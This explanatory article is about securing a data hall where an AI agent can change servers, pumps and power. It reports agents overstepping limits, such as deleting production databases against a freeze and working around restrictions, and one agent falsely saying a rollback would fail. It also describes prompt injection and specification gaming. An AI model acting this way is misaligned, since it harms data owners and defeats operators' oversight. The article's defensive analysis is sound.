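# Securing a room in which an AI controls infrastructure: access, isolation, sealing and monitoring

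## What is a room in which an AI controls infrastructure?

A room in which an AI controls infrastructure is both the physical space and the computing environment in which an AI system runs and from which it can change real equipment, such as servers, networks, power supplies and cooling. Both need securing, because an intruder could get around a steel door by reaching the controls over the network, or get around careful network rules by plugging a laptop into the right socket inside the room. Much of the work of securing such a room is established practice from computer security and the safety engineering of industrial plants, but having an AI model among the parties giving orders inside it is new.

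An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's short definition, that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a program that the model can call, for example to read a temperature or restart a server. Write access is permission to change the state of a system rather than only read it. An agent needs write access to stop a pump, but reading can also do harm, since logs and settings often contain secrets. An operator is a person with the authority to run the room and overrule the agent.

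A hypothetical data hall holds 400 servers, the pumps that circulate their cooling water, the power switches that feed the racks, and the network equipment that connects it all. One AI agent has write access to all of this equipment. Two operators work each shift. They cannot watch 400 servers themselves, which is why someone would want the agent, and also why it is hard to say how much supervision they provide.

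### Advising, asking and acting alone

An AI can advise on a change and leave a person to make it, prepare a change and carry it out once a person approves, or act alone and report afterwards. Cloud companies sell all three in 2026, sometimes within one product.

AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon's cloud division, initially gave advice. AWS (2026) released it for general use on 31 March, for systems in its own cloud, in other clouds and on customers' premises. When an alarm goes off, the agent compares measurements, recent code and recent deployments to look for the cause and, according to AWS, produces a detailed plan for a fix. On 27 July 2026, the change log in AWS's *What's new* described the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, from which only read-only calls could reach a customer's resources. On 25 August, AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes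 itself. An administrator must enable actions that create or modify resources, and an operator must approve each one.

Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE Agent, goes further (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running). In Review mode, the agent might propose restarting a slow web application and warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator then presses Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application and then reports the restart. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for incidents in production systems and Autonomous for test systems and daily health checks. It advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the ones they always approve to Autonomous.

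The defaults are less cautious than that advice. In October 2025 Microsoft wrote that, by default, the agent never executed write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval. In the 2026 documentation, Review is still the agent-wide default, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, and the agent-wide setting applies only where no narrower one exists. A customer who assumes that approval is required by default may therefore be wrong about these automated jobs, which nobody is likely to be watching.

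These systems are already in production. Microsoft made the agent generally available in March 2026 and reported that it runs more than 1,300 such agents on its own services, where they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Those totals do not separate the fixes a person approved from the ones the agent made alone. For physical equipment, the familiar example is Google's use of AI to control data-centre cooling.

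### The path of one command

The model's commands reach the machine through a chain of programs, and a designer can put a check at every link. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) followed one command along the whole chain three days after AWS released directed actions. The test used a practice network with a broken route through its NAT gateway, the device that connects private machines to the internet.

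The model issues a command as text that names a tool and its arguments, here a tool called use_aws and the operation CreateRoute. The text changes nothing until the software around the model, which Pirch and colleagues call the runtime, parses it and runs the tool. The runtime is therefore the earliest place to check the command, and it can reject a tool that is not on its list or an argument that makes no sense. After running the tool, the runtime appends the result to the messages that the model receives on its next turn.

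The service then pauses the call and asks for approval from an operator, who is the next check and the only human one. AWS's technical reference *ApprovalAction* specifies an identifier that ties the operator's decision to that particular call.

After approval the agent receives a temporary credential, the digital key that proves to the cloud what its holder may do. Two sets of permissions limit it. A standing role sets a ceiling, and a session policy, made for this one approval, covers the approved operation and the resources it touches. If R is the set of operations that the role allows and S the set that the session policy allows, the agent can perform only those in both:

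E = R ∩ S

R is wide. The ready-made role, which AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* presents as meant for operator-approved changes, allows every operation in AWS except those of nine services that deal with accounts, identities and access, and it allows a few look-ups even in those. Takayama found this rather broad. S narrows it, because the service can build a session policy only from a list of supported operations that AWS maintains. Takayama saw this with another fault. The agent planned to restore a firewall rule, which the role allowed, but the service blocked the operation because it wasn't on the list.

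A further check prevents AWS's agent from deleting resources, altering the permission boundaries that constrain it, or passing a role to another service. It applies even if the agent's role permits the action and the operator approves it. Without the ban on passing roles, the agent could start a service with a more powerful role and use it to do what the agent itself may not.

The command and its credential go to the management plane, the systems that people and programs use to configure infrastructure, as opposed to the systems that do its ordinary work. The management plane can check the credential and reject it. AWS also keeps a log there that traces every approval and action to the operator who approved it. In Takayama's test, the new route appeared and the application recovered. Inspecting the equipment afterwards is another way to check whether the command had the intended effect, but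 it comes too late if the action is irreversible.

The path ends at physical equipment in the data hall. A command to restart server 212 would go to its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that this controller can switch a server's power, install firmware and change how the machine starts, independently of the server's operating system. Pumps and power switches have their own controllers, and a designer can make these reject commands too, such as one to stop the last running pump.

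A designer can spread the checks along this path or put them in one place. The data hall puts most of them in a gateway, a program outside the agent's control. Every change the agent requests must pass through the gateway, which is part of the supervisor, the software that starts the agent, enforces its limits and records its actions.

### The four zones, and what lies outside them

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for NIST, the US standards institute, which published it on 27 July 2026 as a draft of Special Publication 800-239 and took comments until 25 September. They divide the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones, based on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. Servers in the computing zone train and run the models. The data storage zone holds the models and their training data. The access zone verifies the identity of users and administrators and handles data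 coming in and going out. Administrators use the management zone to configure the other parts, and monitoring and logging also run there.

If the model runs on the data hall's own servers, the agent is unusual under this plan because it spans two zones. The model is a job in the computing zone like any other, but its commands take effect through the management zone, which was built for administrators. The management zone also includes the server controllers, which are on an out-of-band network, a separate network that still works when the main one is down. Write access connects the two zones through a program whose next output nobody can fully predict.

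Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators who could abuse their access, then add in one sentence that AI agents are also "insiders" because of their autonomy. The label fits, since an agent with valid credentials does not need to break in. But they do not develop the idea far, and most of the threats they describe concern outsiders or staff who steal or corrupt models and data. They do recommend final human approval for critical actions, but their example is releasing the wrong model to customers, which is very different from an infrastructure action such as cutting power to a rack.

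Guo and Tomlinson's "AI gateway" also differs from the gateway in the data hall. Theirs filters requests to a model and routes them to a server, while the data hall's gateway examines what the model's outputs would do to the equipment. They regard the AI gateway as a chokepoint that needs rigorous monitoring and protection wherever it is located, and this advice also applies to the data hall's gateway.

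The four zones leave out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel, all of which a companion effort will cover. This division is sensible for writing guidance but awkward for the data hall, because the pumps, the power switches and both operators fall outside the zones, while the agent can go from a server's temperature reading to the pump that cools it in a single step.

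### The reference monitor

An insider who has valid access and may misuse it is an old problem. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it. Guards and locked terminals could not help, since the dangerous user was already inside by right. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reporting for a panel of experts, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device with a list of what that user may do. The list is easiest to picture as a matrix, with those who act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. For the data hall it might look like this:

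| | Server 212 | Other 399 servers | Pumps | Power switches | Network equipment | Gateway's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, as installed | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | none |
| Agent, while restarting server 212 | read, restart | none | none | none | none | none |
| Operator | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |

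Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter proves nothing. It must always be invoked, because any programs allowed to skip it become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. Anderson applies this to the operating system itself. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

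One commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635, failed all of these. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it was far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software. Nor was it safe from tampering, since several teams had broken in.

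The same questions are useful for the products of 2026. The Approve and Deny buttons in Azure's Review mode cover operations on Azure infrastructure. The AI can still send an email, post a message or query an outside data source without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. That may be reasonable for email, but if a hall's cooling system accepts instructions by some route other than the cloud's own commands, the AI could use that route to bypass the approval step.

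Pirch and colleagues apply Anderson's approach to agents. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what users can access. In all four open-source agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so there was no real trust boundary, the point at which a system begins checking commands and data before accepting them. Written instructions to the model do not create such a boundary, because later text can lead the model to ignore them.

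The parts on the trusted side of that line make up the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security rules to hold. If only an instruction in the model's prompt keeps it away from the power switches, the model is one of those parts. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule then holds only with some probability. The paper gives the example of a monitor that denies 99% of forbidden requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could need far fewer.

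The data hall's trusted computing base should include the gateway but not the model. It also includes the machine that runs the gateway, the service that issues credentials and the firmware in the server controllers. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre because it runs beneath the operating system with high privileges and survives a reinstallation.

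The permissions in the matrix can be set by the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions its present task needs. The middle row of the table follows this rule. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent gets its task in plain language, and that the permissions it needs become clear only then. "Restart server 212" is easy to translate into a row of the matrix, but "Find out why the back of the hall is hot and fix it" could require access to almost anything in the room. The rules also need the right level of detail. A person can check a rule written as "stop pump 3", but the command actually sent may only set some register to zero.

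Permission to grant permissions needs particular care, because an agent that can assign roles may be able to rewrite its own row of the matrix. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, within the permissions of the account the customer assigns to it, and gives the command for assigning roles as one example. AWS's ready-made role excludes that kind of operation. Azure's agent can also ask a user for temporary access when its own permissions fall short, so the limits on its access may depend on how strict those users are.

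Even a flawless reference monitor leaves much uncovered. Anderson assumed that the system knows who each user is, that someone protects the site and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. The monitor also checks only whether the agent may perform a kind of operation on a piece of equipment, not whether this is a good time to perform it. If the matrix lets the agent stop pumps, the agent can stop every pump in the hall on the hottest afternoon of the year, and the monitor will correctly approve each command.

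## What can go wrong when an AI has write access?

A harmful command that the access rules allow can have several causes. If the agent in the data hall stops pump 3 at the wrong moment, the pump's controller receives the same message whether the agent misread a temperature, followed an instruction that a stranger hid in a log file, or obeyed a resentful operator. The designer still needs to tell these causes apart, because a precaution against one may do nothing about another.

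### Six causes of a harmful command

The simplest cause is a mistake. An agent with a legitimate task, and with nobody interfering, may confuse server 212 with server 221 or take a live system for a test copy. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, assumes agents of this kind, "benign but fallible", and argues that many of the risks come from giving them more authority than they need rather than from new weaknesses in software. Some of that authority is easy to overlook, because an agent can use any credential or network connection it finds on the machine it runs on, even if nobody meant to grant it. Goel calls this ambient authority. Steps that are harmless one at a time can also add up to a mistake. For example, it may be fine to slow pump 3 or to take pump 4 out of service for maintenance, but not to do both in the same hour.

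An outsider can also plant an instruction in something the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A model receives its operator's request and the contents of a log file in the same stream of text, and it may act on a sentence in the log as if the operator had written it. In the data hall, the sentence could arrive in an error message, a supplier's manual or a maintenance ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that tools can send instructions back to the model. An attacker who controls one minor tool may therefore be able to direct how the agent uses all the others.

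An intruder who copies an agent's secret key or token can send commands in its name without using the model at all. The guidance warns against keys that never change, keys that several agents share, and checking permissions only when the agent starts, because a permission withdrawn later may still work. The theft is hard to spot afterwards because the intruder's commands appear in the log under the agent's name.

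A user can use the agent's permissions without stealing its credentials. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code. It had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

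An agent that takes requests from many people has the same weakness. A technician in the data hall who may only read temperatures could ask it to restart server 212. The agent has permission to do that, so the request passes a check of the agent's row in the access matrix. In Goel's example, a company's agent opens source code for an employee who has no access to it. If A is the set of operations the agent may perform and U the set the user may perform, the safe limit on a request is A ∩ U, and a system that checks only A lets the user do anything in A. Goel suggests giving the agent a token that carries only the user's own authority. Planted instructions exploit a similar confusion, but there the system cannot determine which piece of text led to the command, and therefore whose permissions to apply.

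An agent may also exceed its limits to reach a goal. The guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which the agent meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small real case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes altered the booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In the data hall, an agent told to reduce temperature alarms could raise the temperature at which the alarm sounds.

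Finally, an insider may cause the problem. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This insider is outside the group with authority over those systems, so this is also a confused deputy problem. A careless insider can do as much harm by giving the agent broad permissions to save time, or by leaving a powerful key in a file that it can read.

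### Three losses and a denied report

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles from the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually.

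The missing control was separation between experiments and live data. Replit's apps used one database for both, which Lemkin had not realised, and the freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent's changes can still reach the live database by one indirect route. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database, including deleted columns, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the last protection against data loss by this route is the person who reads the warning.

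PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging (testing) environment. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command. Within nine seconds, the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment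 histories, calendars and emails.

Reports differ on which credential the agent used, but the two companies' statements describe the same token. Crane writes that PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it had access to the whole account, the broadest scope available. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) also describes a long-lived, account-wide token that the agent found on a developer's machine.

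The companies disagree about who is to blame. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab answers that Railway did offer narrower tokens, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the right choice was not obvious. Both may have a point, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not what they can do there. A token created to manage the live service's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the service's data.

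A delay would have protected the database whatever the token's scope. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface. The company also recovered all of PocketOS's data, and Abdelwahab explains that the delete command had made the backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible, so backups need to be quick to restore as well as out of the agent's reach.

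When their users asked for explanations, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the agent at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. These explanations are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a model can generate a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is accurate. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Both cases do show that an agent can run commands its instructions prohibit.

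The third loss is smaller, and Amazon disputes AI's role in it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as its operator and did not need the second approval that such changes normally require.

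Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one region, and that no customers had asked about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage, but Amazon told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company, not at AWS.

The two sides agree on most of what a designer needs to know about the December event. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it does not dispute that one was involved, and it said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. A person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. In either case, the missing controls were a narrower role and a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

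The last case may not have involved an AI. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to premiere on 22 November. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) relayed the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost.

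The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the series would move to 2027 but denied that an AI was the cause. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed and that the raw material still existed. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but it did investigate, and the claim that an AI deleted the series rests on anonymous sources, so this is not a documented case of an agent deleting data. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an AI deleted it.

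More serious incidents have involved the AI companies' own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Designers of the data hall must therefore assume that its agent may try to get past a limit between it and its goal.

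The six agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice rules out the data hall's agent. But cloud companies already sell agents that can change production systems, so a customer who buys one has to work out which commands are dangerous and when.

### Unsafe control actions

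System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this by starting from the harm to be prevented and working back to the commands that could cause it, whoever sends them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems such as aircraft and industrial plants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend system-theoretic approaches for analysing agents.

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and John Thomas (2018) sets out four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what information comes back. Next they take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Lastly they work out how each unsafe case could come about. In the third step, the analysts check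 four possibilities:

- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it.
- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues for too long.

In the data hall, one of the agent's commands is "reduce pump speed". The agent sends it through the gateway to the pump's controller, and sensors report temperature, flow and pressure back. The hazards are overheated cooling water and excessive pressure in the hoses, and the losses to prevent are ruined servers and interrupted work. The agent has good reason to use the command often, because a pump's power draw falls roughly with the cube of its speed. At 80% of full speed, a pump needs about 0.8³, or 51%, of full power.

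Whether a lower speed is safe depends on how much heat the servers give off. Water that absorbs P kilowatts at a flow of m kilograms per second warms by

ΔT = P / (4.19 m)

degrees Celsius, where 4.19 is the number of kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. Suppose the 400 servers give off 400 kW at full load, the pumps move 10 kg of water per second at full speed, and the flow is proportional to the speed. The water arrives at 30 °C and must leave at no more than 45 °C. At full load and full speed it leaves at about 39.5 °C. At half speed it leaves at about 49 °C, which is too hot. At night, with a load of 200 kW, half speed is safe. The lowest safe speed, as a fraction of full speed, is P / 628, which is 64% at full load and 32% at half load.

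| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Result | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A technician closes the valves to half the racks, and the agent leaves the pumps at full speed | Pressure rises and a hose may burst | Above a set pressure, the pump controller slows the pumps itself |
| Wrongly given | The agent sets half speed at full load | The water leaves at 49 °C | The gateway rejects any speed below P / 628 |
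| Mistimed or out of order | The agent sets half speed ten minutes before a large job ends | The water is too hot until the job ends | The gateway checks the load when the command takes effect |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Speed falls by one percentage point per second until the agent sends a stop command. The agent means to stop after 20 seconds but sends the command after 45 | Speed falls to 55%, and at full load the water leaves at about 47 °C | The gateway accepts only commands that name a final speed |

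The access matrix would allow every command in this table, and the first row has no command to check. The last row is a particular danger with agents because a model's turns can be long and vary in length, while an ordinary pump controller responds within a fixed time.

The rules in the right-hand column work whatever the cause of the command. A speed of 50% at full load is too low whether the agent misread a sensor, the agent followed a planted instruction, or a thief sent the command. But the rules depend on a trustworthy reading of the load. If the agent can change the load sensor's settings, it can make a dangerous speed look safe.

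The fourth step can also reveal dangers that the precautions create. Suppose pressure is rising and the agent correctly requests a lower speed, but every change needs an operator's approval and both operators are busy with another alarm. The command arrives late or not at all. An analysis limited to wrongly given commands would show only the benefits of the approval step.

But STPA depends on an accurate picture of the control structure. Crane didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete a database. If PocketOS had drawn a diagram the day before the loss, it would probably have left that route out. STPA also identifies how a command can be unsafe but doesn't estimate how likely each possibility is.

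### How often agents fail

Incident reports are not enough to calculate those probabilities. A failure rate is failures divided by total actions, and the reports include only some of the failures and almost none of the actions. No account of the Replit, PocketOS or Kiro losses gives the number of commands the same products carried out without trouble. Companies also have reasons to keep small failures quiet, while dramatic stories spread quickly even when AI may have had no part in them, as in Sweden. Microsoft's figure of more than 35,000 mitigated incidents counts successes but leaves out failures. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no numbers.

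Incident databases can add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. Anyone who totals such entries to measure the damage agents do would count this one wrongly.

In laboratory tests, Goel ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times in each of four scenarios without protections. The agent used a more powerful tool than it needed in four of the ten runs in one scenario, and followed instructions planted in files in nine of ten in another. In the other two scenarios, which tested whether secrets such as passwords were safe, it behaved unsafely every time. Simple protections reduced these rates substantially. With only ten runs, however, a result of four in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between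 about 12% and 74%. Goel also designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, so even exact rates could not be used to estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary work.

The data hall's operators can estimate an agent's failure rate from their own counts. If the agent has carried out n similar actions without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Microsoft advises watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone. At 20 proposals a day, four weeks yield 560, and a perfect record is still consistent with one bad proposal in 187, or about one every nine days. The estimate also holds only if later conditions resemble those of the trial, and four mild weeks in spring are a poor guide to how the agent will run the pumps in a heatwave.

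## Where are the ways in, and how should people enter?

The gateway checks only the commands that pass through it. A technician with a laptop plugged into pump 3, or a supplier on a remote connection, can stop the pump without going through the agent or the gateway. Both use an access point, which is any physical, network or software route by which a person or program can enter the room or send commands to the equipment in it. A designer needs a full list of access points before deciding how to guard any of them, because an intruder could use one that the list leaves out.

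### The list of access points

For the data hall, the list might look like this:

| Access point | Who may use it | How they prove who they are | What the hall records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and cabinets | Operators, and technicians with an escort | Badge and PIN at the door, a signed-out key at the cabinet | Name, time, camera footage |
| Screen and keyboard at a rack | Operators | Personal account and security key | Each login and command |
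| USB and maintenance ports | Technicians with a job number | An operator checks the person and the device | Device, port, files copied |
| Remote administration | Operators and on-call engineers | Approved workstation, personal account and security key | The whole session |
| Server management controllers | Two named hardware administrators | The same, on a separate network | Logins, power commands, firmware changes |
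| Software updates | The supplier's release system, once an operator accepts the file | The supplier's digital signature | Version, and who accepted it |
| Suppliers' connections | One named engineer, for one fault | Account issued by the hall, and a security key | The whole session |
| Emergency accounts | Operators, when normal login has failed | Sealed password | An alarm, then every command |
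| Text and data the agent reads | Anyone who can write a log line, ticket or manual | Usually nothing | Where each text came from, and what the agent did next |

Some access points are hard to find. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a 2026 guide by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries, covers connecting the computers that run physical equipment. It gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may not appear on any network diagram but is still an edge of the network. The guide also recommends scanning all of an organisation's public internet addresses, including those it believes are unused. A scan could still miss a mobile modem that the maker of the pumps had fitted for its own convenience, because the modem would use the maker's addresses. The hall's operators would have to ask the maker,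 or open the cabinet and look.

The proofs of identity in the table are not equally strong. A signature on an update shows who published the file, but the file may still be harmful. The text the agent reads often comes with no proof of identity at all. For example, a stranger can add a line to a server's log just by sending the server a malformed request.

### How an administrator logs in

Suppose an operator has to change the lowest pump speed that the gateway will accept. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, would have this operator use three accounts. The first is an ordinary one for email and documents. The second can connect to the administration system but can't change anything important there. The third can make changes, and the operator uses it only after connecting with the second. Computers can keep a scrambled copy of the password of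 anyone who logs in, and an intruder can reuse that copy without learning the password. If the third account never logs in to an ordinary computer, an intruder can't steal a copy of its password from one.

The operator uses a privileged access workstation, a computer used only for administration. It has no email or internet access. Its firewall lets it open administrative connections only to the jump host, a well-protected server through which all administration passes. Strict rules on USB sticks close another route for malware, and disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the machine.

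Logging in takes a password and a second proof. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) requires its administrators and suppliers to use a second factor that resists phishing and sits on a separate device, such as a smartcard or a FIDO2 security key (*Security Standard*, 2026). A person can be tricked into typing a code from a phone into a fake login page, but a FIDO2 key responds only to the genuine address. The Australian centre recommends requiring multiple factors at the workstation, the jump host and the equipment.

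The operator reaches the gateway's settings from the jump host. The network blocks direct connections from the workstation to the equipment, and any management connection from an ordinary computer. This makes intruders easier to notice, because an administrative connection from anywhere but the jump host is suspicious. It also makes the jump host a valuable target, and the Australian centre warns that small configuration mistakes can make it a liability.

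The operator's power to change the setting should expire. DWP requires its teams to replace permanent administrative rights with "just-in-time" rights, granted for a task and then withdrawn, where technically feasible. The UK's Cabinet Office limits privileged sessions to 12 hours. With just-in-time rights, an operator who needs them for half an hour a week would hold them for 0.3% of the time. A thief who stole the account usually couldn't change the setting without also getting a request approved.

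Finally, the hall records the session. DWP wants every command traceable to a named person. For the most sensitive privileges, it requires monitoring within 15 minutes and two people, for example one to enable an operation and another to carry it out. A 15-minute delay is short enough to catch a new account that nobody requested, but too long if someone has stopped a pump.

None of this helps if someone can talk an operator into making the change. DWP forbids administrators to act on a phone or video request alone, because AI can imitate a colleague's voice and face. They must confirm the request through a second channel that verifies the sender cryptographically.

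### Tiers of administration, and where an AI fits

DWP sorts administrative work into four tiers by the damage a compromise could do. Tier 0 is the root of trust, such as the account that controls all other accounts. Tier 1 covers powerful functions on critical systems, tier 2 covers a small number of components, and tier 3 allows only constrained actions. Two of DWP's examples closely match the data hall. Setting the operating thresholds of a critical control system is tier 1, while changing a value within limits set by a more trusted administrator is tier 3. So the operator does tier 1 work when changing the minimum pump speed, and the agent does tier 3 work when picking a speed above that minimum. An account must not be able to reset the password of an account in a more trusted tier.

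The standard also covers permission to modify an AI model's training data or its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy*, updated in June 2026, adds the software pipeline that runs the model. Under these rules, anyone who can replace the data hall's model is a privileged user, even without access to the pumps.

DWP's one-sentence rule for agents says that the department must approve any agentic tool and that the tool's use must be traceable to a named user and a unique agent ID, with full logging and monitoring. DWP does not assign agents to a tier. The named user can also be hard to identify, because an agent may act without being asked, as when the data hall's agent slows a pump at three in the morning on its own schedule. The hall could name the senior operator on shift, but that person may learn of the command only from the log.

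### Browse-down

The login procedure is only as secure as the computer the operator uses. An administrator should work from a machine at least as trustworthy as the system it controls, an arrangement called browse-down. Browse-up is the reverse, such as managing the hall's network from a laptop that also receives email. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025), a specification from the European telecoms standards body, prohibits browse-up. Even a well-secured office computer is unsuitable for administration, because people need email, chat and the web for work, and an attacker can get in through any of these.

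The rule limits what an intruder gains if a website infects the machine used for browsing. If that machine is the administration workstation, the intruder can do whatever the operator can. If the operator instead connects from the workstation to a separate, less trusted machine to browse, the intruder controls a web browser and has no easy way into the workstation.

A jump host does not fix browse-up, though many designers assume it does. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* (2019) explains that malware on the administrator's laptop can wait until the administrator has logged in, even with two-factor authentication, and then take over the open session, as criminals do with online banking. The jump host would record the intruder's commands under the administrator's name.

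DWP's rules are looser here. Its standard also requires browse-down, but it makes privileged workstations the default only for tiers 0 and 1. Remote work in tiers 2 and 3 goes through jump hosts, which leaves some doubt about whether an office laptop is acceptable for tier 2. DWP's policy also accepts virtual workstations, while ETSI defines the workstation as a physical device. A large department with many minor administrators may find the saving worthwhile. The data hall has little reason to accept the weaker version, because it has few administrators and two physical workstations at the control desk would serve a whole shift.

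NCSC treats a device as untrusted if it browses the web or reads external email. NCSC wrote the test for people's computers, but it also fits an agent that reads suppliers' manuals and outside tickets, because strangers can write that text. When such an agent sends commands to the pumps, it is "browsing up", which means controlling a system from a less trusted one. The gateway does not change this, and neither would a jump host. The gateway can reject a dangerous pump speed, but it cannot detect whether the agent chose a permitted speed to meet the operator's goals or a stranger's.

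### Suppliers and their laptops

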